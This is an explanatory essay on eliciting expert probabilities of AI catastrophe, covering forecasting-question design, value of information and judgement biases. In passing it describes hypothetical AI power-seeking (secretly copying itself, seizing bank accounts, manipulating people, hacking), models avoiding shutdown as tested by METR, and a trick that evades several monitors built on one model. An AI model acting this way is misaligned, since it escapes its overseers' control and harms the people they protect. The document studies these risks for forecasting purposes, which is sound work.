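Sharing a model makes experts' answers comparable. If everyone on a panel estimates the same events, the organisers can see where people disagree and calculate how much the disagreement affects the result. In the fault tree for the grid attack, suppose one expert gives slow approval a 20% chance and another gives it 60%. The probability of the top event rises only from 6.2% to 10.1%, so the panel might better spend its time on something else. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* promotes models partly as a way for people on opposite sides to communicate.

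But a shared model can make people seem to agree when they don't. For example, two experts might both give each of the four safety measures in Barrett and Baum's tree a 50% chance of failing, but the first thinks any single measure is enough, while the second thinks developers need all four. In a shared tree with a fixed gate, their answers would be identical, and the organisers would report a consensus. If asked directly about the overall risk, the first would have said 6% and the second 94%.

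An expert who rejects the structure of a shared model also cannot fill it in honestly. She may adjust her figures until the total looks right to her, but then her answers no longer describe the events they are supposed to. Averaging them with other experts' answers gives numbers that are hard to interpret.

Separate models avoid this, but they are much harder to combine. Twenty experts may draw 20 diagrams with different variables, and organisers can't average one expert's probability that "the company acts too late" with another's that "regulation is weak". The only figure the diagrams have in common is the probability of the final harm, which organisers could have asked for without any diagrams. The diagrams do explain why the experts differ, but somebody has to read and compare them all.

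MTAIR put the disputes into the shared model as variables. A user who thinks AI will improve gradually can set the variable for that question accordingly and see what follows. This works well unless one side rejects the concept behind a variable, as some researchers reject "human-level AI", because then no setting represents their view.

A sensible compromise would be for the organisers to define the hazard and the harm, precisely enough to pass the clairvoyant test, and for each expert to draw the path between them alone. The group would then reduce the drawings to two or three structures that cover the main disagreements. Everyone would estimate the probabilities in each structure and how likely each structure was to be right.

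That last question can matter more than all the others. Suppose an expert is 70% confident that any one of the four safety measures is enough, and 30% confident that developers need all four. Her overall probability of failure should be 0.7 × 6% + 0.3 × 94%, or about 32%, and most of that comes from the structure she thinks is probably wrong. If the organisers had given her only the structure she thinks more likely, she would have answered 6%.

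## Turning a model into questions that can be forecast

The boxes in a causal model usually contain only a few words, such as "regulation is weak" or "AI systems seek power". Experts can debate the causes and effects of weak regulation without agreeing on what counts as weak, but they need a shared definition to forecast it. A forecasting question needs an observable event, a deadline, and a rule for deciding the answer. Forecasters say a question "resolves" when someone applies the rule and records a yes or no.

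This requirement is stricter than the clairvoyant test. Suppose the question is whether an AI system will secretly copy itself to an outside computer before 2030. A clairvoyant could answer this once the terms were defined, but nobody else could if the copy stayed hidden. The clairvoyant test is enough for organisers who only want to know what experts believe. If they also want to score the forecasts or use the event as a warning, ordinary people have to be able to find out whether it happened.

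### Rewriting "AI systems seek power"

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) includes both the loose ideas that experts gave in interviews and the questions made from them. One expert suggested "power-seeking behavior", meaning conflicts that lead people to shut an AI system down. The table starts with an even looser version of this idea. Its fourth row summarises the published question, and its last row adds an invented rule for deciding the answer.

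| Wording | What is still missing |
|---|---|
| AI systems seek power | Almost everything |
| An AI system tries to gain resources or influence that its developers didn't intend it to have | A way for anyone to know |
| Developers shut down an AI system because it sought power | A deadline and a definition of seeking power |
| By 2050, developers try to disable or destroy an AI system that cost at least $5 million to develop, after it does at least one of seven listed things | A source for the answer |
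| The same, as confirmed by the developer or a regulator in a public statement before April 2051 | Rulings on borderline cases |

The seven things include taking over a bank account, manipulating people into acting on the system's behalf, spreading copies of itself, and hacking. The system has to do them "autonomously", which people could interpret differently. If a developer tells a model to attack a practice network and the model attacks a real one, a resolver would have to decide whether the model acted autonomously. The resolver would also have to decide whether a two-week pause counts as disabling the system.

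The event has also changed, since the original node was about what AI systems do and the final question is largely about how people react. If a system seeks power and nobody notices, the answer is no. It is also no if the company notices but keeps the system running because it is profitable, which seems more dangerous than a shutdown. But a shopping agent that opens an account without permission could produce a yes if its developer switches it off the same afternoon. A yes is therefore evidence of both dangerous behaviour and working oversight, so two forecasters could reasonably draw opposite conclusions from it.

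Other nodes lost more of their meaning when they were turned into forecastable questions. One expert worried that the most talented people would turn from useful work to extracting wealth, while beneficial institutions collapsed. The resolvable version resolves yes if the American or European score on an index of perceived corruption falls by ten points. Another expert described AI locking many people out of control over their own lives, followed by an inadequate response. The published question gives exact thresholds for the lockout, such as AI systems preventing 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, but leaves out the response.

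Where no observable event would do, the questions rely on someone's opinion. The question on "strategically aware" AI resolves as yes if Joe Carlsmith, who defined the concept, says he is at least 90% confident that such a system exists. This makes the question easy to resolve, but forecasters have to predict Carlsmith's judgement as well as the technology.

McCaslin's team made these compromises deliberately. For each node, a writer drafted several versions and considered how each could produce a misleading yes or no, how easily someone could settle it, and how much effort it would take to read. The team also moved thresholds or dropped conditions when the answer looked almost certain, because forecasters learn little from a question whose answer they already know. These changes make a question more informative but may take it further from what the expert had in mind.

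### Interviews built around a conditional tree

McCaslin and her colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) used conditional trees, which are simplified Bayesian networks, to look for the near-term events that would be most informative about a distant outcome. A tree starts from today's probability of the outcome, branches on earlier events, and shows how the probability would change along each branch. As in MTAIR's map of disagreements, an arrow doesn't have to represent a cause.

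The team interviewed 24 people for about an hour each. Twenty-one were experts on AI or existential risk, and three were "superforecasters", generalists with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The usual procedure was as follows:

1. The interviewee gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. (Extinction meant a population below 5,000, with AI as a direct or proximate cause.)
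2. The interviewee thought of events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by an early date, often 2030, and would do most to raise that probability.
3. They chose the best event, or combined several, and made it more specific.
4. They gave a new probability of extinction, supposing the event had happened.
5. They repeated the exercise for two later dates, such as 2050 and 2070, to build a path of increasingly strong warnings.

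Interviewees could win $1,000 if an idea they proposed became one of the most valuable questions. Even with the 10% rule, they tended to suggest dramatic, improbable events instead of more likely but duller ones. The interviewers later thought they should have asked for each event's probability as well as its effect.

The team found the experts through recommendations from the project's funder and its own contacts. Thirteen of the 21 put the risk of extinction above 10%, and only one put it below 1%, so the ideas come mostly from people who were already worried. The team wrote 75 questions from the interviews. Its list also includes ideas marked "not completed", such as a future in which the economy is "getting crazy".

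Eight superforecasters then judged the questions, first spending about a minute on each of the 75. The team used these quick answers, along with rankings from five colleagues standing in for worried experts, to choose a short list. The superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each question that reached the longer survey. For every question, they gave the probability that the answer would be yes and the probability of extinction if it were.

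### Value of information

The ranking used value of information, which measures how much learning the answer to one question is expected to change a forecast of another. Call the distant outcome U and the indicator c. The formula has two parts:

VOI = P(c) × D(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U|not c), P(U))

D(q, p) = q × log₂(q / p) + (1 − q) × log₂((1 − q) / (1 − p))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a new probability q has moved from an old one p. It is zero if the forecast stays the same. The formula weights the movement for each possible answer by how likely that answer is.

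Someone who starts with a very low forecast can't expect to learn much from any question, because they are already nearly certain. To compare people fairly, the team divided each result by the most that person could possibly learn, which is what they would gain from being told whether U happens. That maximum is the entropy of U, a measure of uncertainty:

H(U) = −P(U) × log₂ P(U) − (1 − P(U)) × log₂(1 − P(U))

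Percentage of maximum VOI = 100 × VOI / H(U)

Suppose a forecaster gives an AI catastrophe a 5% chance. An indicator has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, she would raise her forecast to 15%, and if it doesn't, she would lower it to 2.5%. These figures are consistent, because 0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 2.5% = 5%. The calculation is:

- If the indicator happens, D = 0.15 × log₂(0.15/0.05) + 0.85 × log₂(0.85/0.95) = 0.1013.
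- If it doesn't, D = 0.025 × log₂(0.025/0.05) + 0.975 × log₂(0.975/0.95) = 0.0115.
- VOI = 0.2 × 0.1013 + 0.8 × 0.0115 = 0.0295 bits.
- The maximum, H(U), is 0.2864 bits, so the indicator scores 0.0295 / 0.2864, or about 10.3%.

Learning the answer would therefore remove about a tenth of her uncertainty, on average. Two other invented indicators for the same forecaster show why the probability of the event matters as much as its effect:

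| Chance of the indicator | Forecast if it happens | Forecast if it doesn't | Percentage of maximum VOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 2.5% | 10.3% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 4.9% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 6% | 4% | 0.5% |

The event in the second row would be terrifying, but she will almost certainly learn only that it didn't happen.

People find such conditional forecasts hard. Someone who gives extinction a 1% chance can't consistently give an indicator a 20% chance and extinction a 10% chance if the indicator occurs, because those two numbers already imply at least a 2% chance of extinction. The superforecasters often made this mistake at first, and the survey prompted them to revise their answers. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, an essay on work done with Rajashree Agrawal, instead keeps inconsistent answers and treats them as a sign that thinking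 about the indicator changed the person's mind. That may be true, but the score then combines the effect of learning the indicator's outcome with the effect of reconsidering the original forecast.

The essay also rules out indicators whose definitions overlap with the outcome, since "AI causes extinction and the stock market falls" would score very well but be useless. Overlap is partly a matter of degree. The highest-scoring question in the FRI study was whether, by 2050, AI would unintentionally kill more than a million people and the world would respond inadequately. A yes would be highly informative but would come rather late as a warning, and the formula doesn't account for whether an answer arrives early enough to act on.

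### How the questions compared with popular ones

McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with ten popular AI questions from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular questions. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. If the two kinds were equally informative, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in 40 (p = .025). Among questions for 2050 to 2070, those from the interviews were 11 times as informative, but with so few questions the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10).

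The comparison favours the interview questions for a reason unrelated to interviewing. Most of them were in the survey because they had done well in screening, which relied partly on quick judgements by the same eight people. The platform questions were chosen for their popularity, and people may like a question about AI-made films without thinking it has any bearing on extinction. As a check, the team also included two questions chosen at random from the bottom half of its own list. These scored 0.02% and 0.26% of the maximum, while the ten platform questions averaged about 0.12%. Two questions are too few to settle the matter, but they suggest that the advantage came from interviewing and screening together. Nobody has screened a few hundred platform questions in the same way to see how the best of them would score.

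One enthusiastic forecaster can also raise an average when only seven or eight people answer. One such forecaster raised the average for the lockout question, which ranked first among those due by 2030. Every question had at least one respondent who would learn little or nothing from it.

Seven of the superforecasters later considered all 16 combinations of answers to four leading questions. Their average forecast of extinction would be 10.7 times as high if all four events happened and 0.3 times as high if none did. Their average unconditional forecast had also risen, from 0.25% in the main survey of July 2023 to 0.94%. Two people had roughly quadrupled their estimates and the other five had not changed theirs. McCaslin's team say that events in the intervening months, or the exercise itself, might explain the rise.

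A high score means that forecasters expect to change their minds, but they might not, or they might change them in the wrong direction. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence on how accurate conditional forecasts are.

### What experts and superforecasters would learn from

Eleven experts who were worried about AI also answered part of the survey, with four to six people on each question. Their average probability of extinction was 16.8%. The table gives the percentage of maximum VOI for each group on six questions:

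| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems lock many people out of voting, banking, travel, the internet, housing or jobs, by 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Developers shut down a power-seeking AI system, by 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts think small groups could soon make an extinction-level pathogen, by 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| AI matches human intelligence, by 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |
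| Heavy investment in AI with little attention to safety, by 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No general AI system that is also aligned, by 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |

Experts and superforecasters both thought they would learn something from concrete harms. The experts also wanted to know about capabilities and alignment, meaning whether a system's aims and behaviour match what people intend, but the superforecasters found those topics barely informative. The samples are so small that McCaslin and colleagues can't rule out chance as the explanation.

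The wording of the last question may explain part of the gap between experts and superforecasters. The question resolves as yes if no AI system is both generally capable and aligned, so a yes could mean that a powerful, misaligned system exists or that nobody has built a powerful system at all. On average, a yes would raise the experts' forecasts by about half and lower the superforecasters' by about a fifth. Perhaps the experts were picturing the dangerous case and the superforecasters the harmless one. Splitting the question in two would show whether the groups disagree or just read the question differently.

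The lockout question has a similar problem. A disaster might show that AI is dangerous, but it might also frighten governments into acting. Experts' forecasts of extinction would nearly double after a lockout. When a reader found this surprising, the Forecasting Research Institute pointed to another of its projects, in which a largely overlapping group of worried experts said that disasters that killed many people or did great damage would make them *less* worried, mostly because they expected a strong response. The two questions differ in the kind of harm they describe, and the small groups that answered them were not identical. But the expert who proposed the lockout had also specified an inadequate response. The question's writers left that out, so each respondent had to guess what the response would be.

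### An adversarial collaboration that hardly changed anyone's mind

That other project was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Experts and superforecasters had given very different forecasts in an earlier FRI tournament, and some readers thought the participants hadn't engaged with one another's arguments. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a more intensive attempt in April and May 2023, with 11 experts who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks they read, debated online and on video calls, and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their forecasts and would mostly be known by 2030.

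At the start, the median worried participant gave a 25% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.10%. By the end the figures were 20% and 0.12%. The debate caused little of even this small change. Of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because politicians and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

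The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the result. The groups also largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically important thinking by 2100.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would shift their views. Years of further progress without such a finding would reassure the worried group. Yet the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to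 about 21.5.

The Forecasting Research Institute plausibly suggests that no single question did better because, if a better one existed, the two sides would probably already disagree less. The groups were also uncertain about different things. The worried participants would have learned most from questions about alignment research, and the sceptics from questions about lethal technologies and harmful power-seeking. One indicator, whether their own peers would change their minds, was highly informative for both groups.

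The two groups were closer on the longer term. The worried group gave a median probability of 40%, and the sceptics 30%, to a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, such as a collapse in population or well-being. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, a disagreement that questions due by 2030 can do little to settle.

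The search for cruxes was still useful, because it showed which evidence each side would accept and ruled out some popular candidates. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities turned out to be weak cruxes, so arguing about next year's benchmark scores, for example, is unlikely to change an opponent's view of extinction risk.

### Waiting for 2030, and automating the writing

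FRI posted the extinction question on Manifold and Metaculus, along with four of the most informative indicators, including the lockout and the power-seeking shutdown. The earliest deadlines are in 2030. McCaslin and colleagues suggest returning to the participants then to see whether they revise their forecasts as they said they would. That would be a much better test than the scores so far, although it wouldn't show whose forecast for 2100 was right.

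Cost is the main obstacle to wider use of the method. McCaslin's team recommend shorter interviews, one or two questions from each, and help from language models. Language models were tested for this in an early trial at Manifest, a forecasting conference, in 2023. Half the participants wrote indicators for hard questions, such as what share of married couples would be same-sex in 2050, and the other half judged the indicators by forecasting. *The promise of conditional forecasting* reports that indicators from a specially trained version of GPT-3.5 scored higher on average than those written by people, and that the judges didn't know which were which. The essay stresses that the trial was small.

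By 2026, language models could write resolvable questions in bulk. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that follows much the same stages as the human writers. It takes a text, such as a news article, and proposes up to seven loose questions about the future. A model with web access then adds precise criteria to each question, and other models check its quality, whether it is ambiguous and whether software could later find the answer. The system made 14,073 questions from 2,500 texts, and 1,499 remained after the checks and the removal of duplicates. All were due to resolve within about three months.

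A human forecaster carefully settled 100 of the questions and found that three had no valid answer because the data needed weren't available. Bosse and colleagues estimate from this a failure rate of about 4%, compared with about 8% for Metaculus in the past. The comparison slightly favours the new questions, since Metaculus also has questions that run for decades and cover more unusual subjects. Other forecasters rated 149 of the questions. They accepted about three-quarters, found 17% trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

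The system also settled the questions itself, with an error rate of about 5%. A person took 13 minutes on average to settle each one, or about 325 hours for the whole set. The system had the most trouble establishing that something obscure had *not* happened, since a lack of news is poor evidence if nobody would have reported the event. Many questions about AI risk have this problem. For example, a search engine may find nothing about power-seeking inside a company because there was none, or because the company kept it quiet.

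Bosse's team also tested whether preparatory questions improve forecasts. For 500 questions, one language model wrote three to five subquestions, another researched and forecast each one, and a third gave the final answer. The Brier score, which is the average squared error of the probabilities, fell from 0.141 to 0.132. This is modest evidence that preparation makes probabilities more accurate, though it is some of the more direct evidence available. The forecasts with subquestions also drew on more research, done two days later, which may explain the gain. Another limitation is that the forecasters were language models predicting events a few weeks away.

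The system doesn't yet do what the interviews were for, because it starts from the news instead of a risk model and doesn't measure how much an answer would change a forecast of something larger. Bosse and colleagues leave conditional questions to future work, and suggest AI development and biosecurity as subjects. An obvious next experiment would be to give such a system the experts' loose ideas from 2024, have it write its own versions, and ask the experts whether those or the human writers' versions were closer to what they had meant.

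## How the structure of a problem changes the probabilities experts give

Experts who receive the same precisely worded question and the same evidence may still give different probabilities, depending on how the organisers structure the risk model. Listing more ways for an event to happen tends to raise the estimate, while dividing one path to it into many necessary steps tends to lower it.

### A car that won't start

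In the best-known demonstration, *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) used a tree diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start. The full tree had six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". One group of students saw this tree and estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged under each branch. Two other groups saw trees with three of the named branches missing, but anyone who noticed the gap could still put the missing failures under "all other problems".

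The three researchers reported the average answers again in a later review, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*:

| Branch | Full tree (93 people) | Starting, ignition and mischief removed (29) | Battery, fuel and engine removed (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | – |
| Starting system | 19.5% | – | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | – | 34.3% |
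| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | – |
| Mischief | 5.1% | – | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| "All other" if people had adjusted fully | – | 46.8% | 61.1% |

In the middle group, the missing branches accounted for 39 percentage points. "All other problems" grew by only 6.2 points, about a sixth of that, and people spread the rest over the branches they could see. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start than people who saw the full tree. This second result is more worrying for anyone estimating the probability of a catastrophe, because a missing branch lowers the total.

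The researchers repeated the exercise with professional mechanics who had about 15 years of experience on average. Mechanics who saw the full tree gave a total of 44.1% to "all other problems" and the three branches missing from the pruned tree. Those who saw the pruned tree gave 21.5% to "all other problems". Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as laypeople. That seems a little harsh, because by the same calculation as before, the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to the right place, against 16% for the students. But the groups had only 13 and 16 mechanics, and they still lost more than half of the missing share. In a later experiment, described in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about a subject were less biased but also failed to adjust completely.

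The error has at least three possible explanations. People may forget causes that are missing from the tree. They may assign a missing cause to a branch that is shown, for instance by counting a loose cable as a battery problem. Or they may trust, fairly sensibly, that whoever drew the tree included everything important. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested all three, partly by varying how credible the tree's source seemed. They found support for forgetting and for ambiguous branches, but not for trust. Telling experts that a diagram is only a draft may therefore do little to reduce the error.

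Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people judged a branch more important when it was presented as two branches, although adding detail within branches made little difference. So the number of lines a danger gets on the form may affect its total, which is another reason to be careful with the 24-category Delphi study.

AI experts may well do worse than the mechanics, who have seen hundreds of cars that wouldn't start. No AI expert has seen an AI catastrophe, so none can fill in a missing branch from experience. Researchers could test this cheaply by showing half a panel Barrett and Baum's tree and the other half the same tree with a few branches removed.

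### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler tried to explain such results in *Support Theory* (1994). In ordinary probability theory, an event has the same probability however anyone describes it. Tversky and Koehler proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions instead. Each description has some "support", meaning how strong the evidence for it seems, and the judged probability of A rather than B is A's share of the total:

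P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Suppose someone now "unpacks" A, replacing a general description with a list of separate possibilities, A₁ and A₂, which can't both be true. The theory holds that the list has at least as much support as the general description:

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) = s(A₁) + s(A₂)

In an invented example, investigators ask who caused a power cut. "Criminals" has a support of 2 and "someone or something else" also has 2, so the judged probability of criminals is 50%. The investigators then unpack the second description into a foreign state, an employee, and an AI system acting without instructions. If each has a support of 1, their total is 3, and the judged probability of criminals falls to 2/5, or 40%, even though nobody has learned anything new about the power cut.

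The theory predicts that judged probabilities will add up to 100% when there are two possibilities and to more than 100% when people judge three or more separately. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues tested this on doctors in *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995). At Stanford, 59 hospital doctors read about a young woman with abdominal pain. Half gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and the others had three more diagnoses on their list. "None of the above" averaged 50% on the short list. On the long list, the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" came to 69% in total, and the average for gastroenteritis was 16%, compared with 31% on the short list.

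Doctors reading the short list may simply have forgotten appendicitis. The researchers' next experiment leaves little room for forgetting. At Tel Aviv University, 52 experienced physicians read about a 67-year-old man who had had a heart attack. Each judged one of four outcomes:

| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Dies in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
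| Lives between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

All of these doctors must have known that patients may live for five years. They seem to have given more weight to the outcome they were asked about than to the unnamed alternatives, and every group overestimated the frequency reported in the medical literature. When 149 medical students estimated the probability either that the patient would survive the hospital stay or that he would die, the averages were 78% for survival and 21% for death. These add up to 99%, close to the 100% that support theory predicts when there are only two possibilities.

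Listing more possibilities also changed what medical students recommended. The students read about a woman with a fever and a headache, followed by a sentence saying that many diagnoses were possible. 20% recommended a brain scan when that sentence named only sinusitis, and 32% did when it also named four more serious conditions.

People might reasonably take a question about a particular outcome as a hint that it is likely. Redelmeier and colleagues argue that the Tel Aviv doctors had less reason to do so, because they knew that others were judging different outcomes. In another experiment, Tversky and Koehler asked people to estimate the percentage of couples with a given number of children, and set that number by the last digit of each person's telephone number. The estimates for the different numbers still added up to more than 100%.

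Dividing a possibility into parts can raise the probability people give it, even when they have experience in the field. In *Auditor Probability Judgments* (2003), experienced staff of large accounting firms judged the likelihood of events at a client company. Dividing one possibility into four that together covered the same events more than doubled its perceived likelihood.

Some experiments went against the theory. When Leblanc (1996) suggested alternative diagnoses to novice diagnosticians, their belief in the original diagnosis didn't fall. Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found that the probabilities people gave to some pairs of opposite possibilities added up to more than 100%, and to others less. Sloman and colleagues showed in 2004 that unpacking a category into examples can even lower its estimated probability if the examples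 are atypical. For instance, "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" brings to mind weaker candidates than "disease" does. A risk modeller who illustrates "loss of control over AI" with three atypical scenarios could therefore make experts think it less likely.

### When the longer story seems likelier

A detailed description can seem more probable than a general one even when it can't be. P(A and B) can never exceed P(A), because A happens whenever A and B both happen. People who judge otherwise commit the conjunction fallacy. *Extensional vs. Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) gives the example of Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about discrimination as a student. Of 142 students, 85% thought it more probable that she was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller.

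Tversky and Kahneman found the same error among professional forecasters. In July 1982, they asked half of the 115 participants at a forecasting conference for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked the others for the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations that year. The geometric mean, which limits the influence of very high answers, was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The invasion gave forecasters a reason for the suspension, so they judged the combination more than three times as likely, although it was less probable.

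Risk scenarios, such as the earlier story of the untested tool and the slow withdrawal, have the same form. Every added detail makes the story less probable. But an expert who reads the story may well give it a higher probability than another expert gives to the broader event "a criminal group causes at least $10 billion of damage with an AI model", which includes that story and thousands of others.

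Some people may commit the fallacy because they take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. The error is also less common when people count cases. Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 *and* had had one. 65% of people gave the second group the higher figure, but only 25% did when others were asked for the number of men out of 100. Similarly, *Support Theory* reports that unpacking raises probability estimates more than frequency estimates. An organiser could ask an expert to imagine 100 companies releasing similar models, although this is harder for an event that could only happen once.

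Imagining an event can also make it seem more likely. Just before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. People tended to expect the result they had imagined. In 1985, Steven Sherman and others qualified this finding by telling students about an invented disease that was supposedly spreading on a campus. Students who imagined having it with familiar symptoms, such as headaches and low energy, thought they were more likely to catch it, but those who imagined vague symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to. The effect therefore seems to depend on how easily people can imagine the event.

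Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports a similar effect among political experts. After they worked through detailed scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan, their probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to well over 100%. The open-minded experts, who usually forecast better, were more susceptible to this effect than the dogmatic ones. These results are the best psychological argument against asking for probabilities straight after a scenario workshop. The workshop may still be worthwhile if it uncovers a danger nobody had considered.

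Slovic and colleagues warn that discussing a remote hazard may make it seem riskier, regardless of the evidence. They cite early leaders of recombinant DNA research, who soon regretted mentioning hypothetical dangers after the public debate filled with frightening stories. The same mechanism can also make experts overlook failures they find hard to imagine, just as flood-plain residents tend to treat the worst recent flood as the worst possible one. A higher estimate after an imagination exercise may therefore exaggerate the risk or correct an earlier failure of imagination, and the change alone doesn't show which.

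### Carlsmith's six premises

Long chains of conditions may have the opposite effect. Carlsmith's 2021 argument about power-seeking AI is the usual example. His estimates concern the period to 2070, and each assumes that the earlier premises are true:

| Premise, in simplified form | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand their strategic situation | 65% | 65% |
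| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Making such systems safe is much harder than making unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost nearly all its power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

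The final figure changes a lot if the individual probabilities all shift slightly in the same direction. Raising each of the first five by ten percentage points gives 12%, and lowering each by ten points gives 1.8%. Few people could justify choosing 65% over 75% for a technology that doesn't exist yet. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, uses the term "multiple stage fallacy" for listing many stages that lead to an outcome, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying them to get a number that is too small. He thinks people make three mistakes when they do this. They don't adjust the probabilities of later stages enough for what they would have learned if the earlier ones had happened, they are reluctant to give any stage a probability near 100%, and they overlook other routes to the same outcome.

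His main example is an article from August 2015 in which the statistician Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages. With a 50% chance at each, Trump would have had about a 2% chance overall. Trump's win doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, since unlikely things happen. The stronger criticism is that his chance at each later stage should have been well above 50%, because a candidate who had survived closer scrutiny and done well in the early states would clearly have been stronger than he had looked in August.

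Defenders of step-by-step estimates have some good replies. Carlsmith made each probability conditional on the earlier premises, so a critic has to argue that he adjusted too little for a specific premise. Some outcomes do require many things to go wrong. Anyone could use the label "multiple stage fallacy" to dismiss a correct calculation, and the label doesn't provide a better estimate.

Asking for one overall probability has its own bias. In a 1973 experiment by the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel, most people preferred betting on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red to betting on drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red. The run of seven has a probability of only 48%. People thus tend to overestimate a conjunction when they judge it as a whole, so if an expert's direct estimate is higher than the product of her estimates for each step, the product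 isn't necessarily too low. The evidence for the multiple stage fallacy comes more from examples and reasoning than from experiments like this one.

Multiplying the probabilities of many steps also weakens claims of safety. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, point out that high confidence in the main claim of a safety case requires extremely high confidence in every claim beneath it. If the main claim requires 20 independent claims to be true, and each has a probability of 95%, the main claim has a probability of only 36%. A company that considers a catastrophe improbable because it requires six steps should therefore be just as suspicious of a 20-step argument for its own safety.

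### Steps that share a cause

Yudkowsky's first complaint is about dependence, and its effect can be large. Three steps with a probability of 50% each have a joint probability of 0.5³, or 12.5%, if they are independent. Now suppose that all three depend on a shared condition, such as a reckless race between AI companies, which itself has a probability of 50%. Each step has a probability of 90% if there is a race and 10% if there isn't. Each step still has an overall probability of 50%, but the joint probability is now:

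0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 0.365

The chance of all three steps happening has nearly tripled, although the probability of each step on its own has not changed. With six such steps, the chance of all of them happening would rise from 1.6% to 26.6%, about 17 times as high.

An expert who conditions properly can reach the same answer without mentioning the race. She gives the first step 50%. If it happens, a race is much more likely, so she should give the second step 82%. If both happen, she should give the third 89%, and 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89 is again about 0.365. Few people would move from 50% to 82% by instinct. An expert who raised the later steps only to 60% would get 18%, about half the correct answer, while believing she had allowed for dependence.

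A single cause can also disable several safeguards at once. Slovic and colleagues give the example of the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their control cables ran close together. If five systems each had an independent 10% chance of failing, all five would fail together in one case in 100,000. Adding a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fire that disables all five would make this about 100 times as likely. An AI company with several monitors built on the same language model may have a similar problem, since a trick that gets past one monitor may get past the rest.

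Touzet and colleagues find that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependence between events. Murray and colleagues have experts give a range for each step of a risk scenario, and combine the steps in a computer simulation that draws thousands of random values from those ranges. This carries the uncertainty about each step into the total. But a simulation includes dependence between steps only if modellers build it in. If it draws each value separately, it treats the steps as unrelated, and its final range will look more reassuring than it should.

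### Whether dividing a problem makes estimates more accurate

The studies so far mostly show that people are inconsistent, and don't settle whether dividing a problem makes estimates more accurate. Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong tested this in a 1994 paper, *Judgmental Decomposition*. In their experiments, 280 people made 1,078 estimates for ten problems, either directly or by estimating several parts and multiplying them. Multiplying parts improved accuracy when the answer was an extreme number that people were very uncertain about, but it often made estimates worse for other problems.

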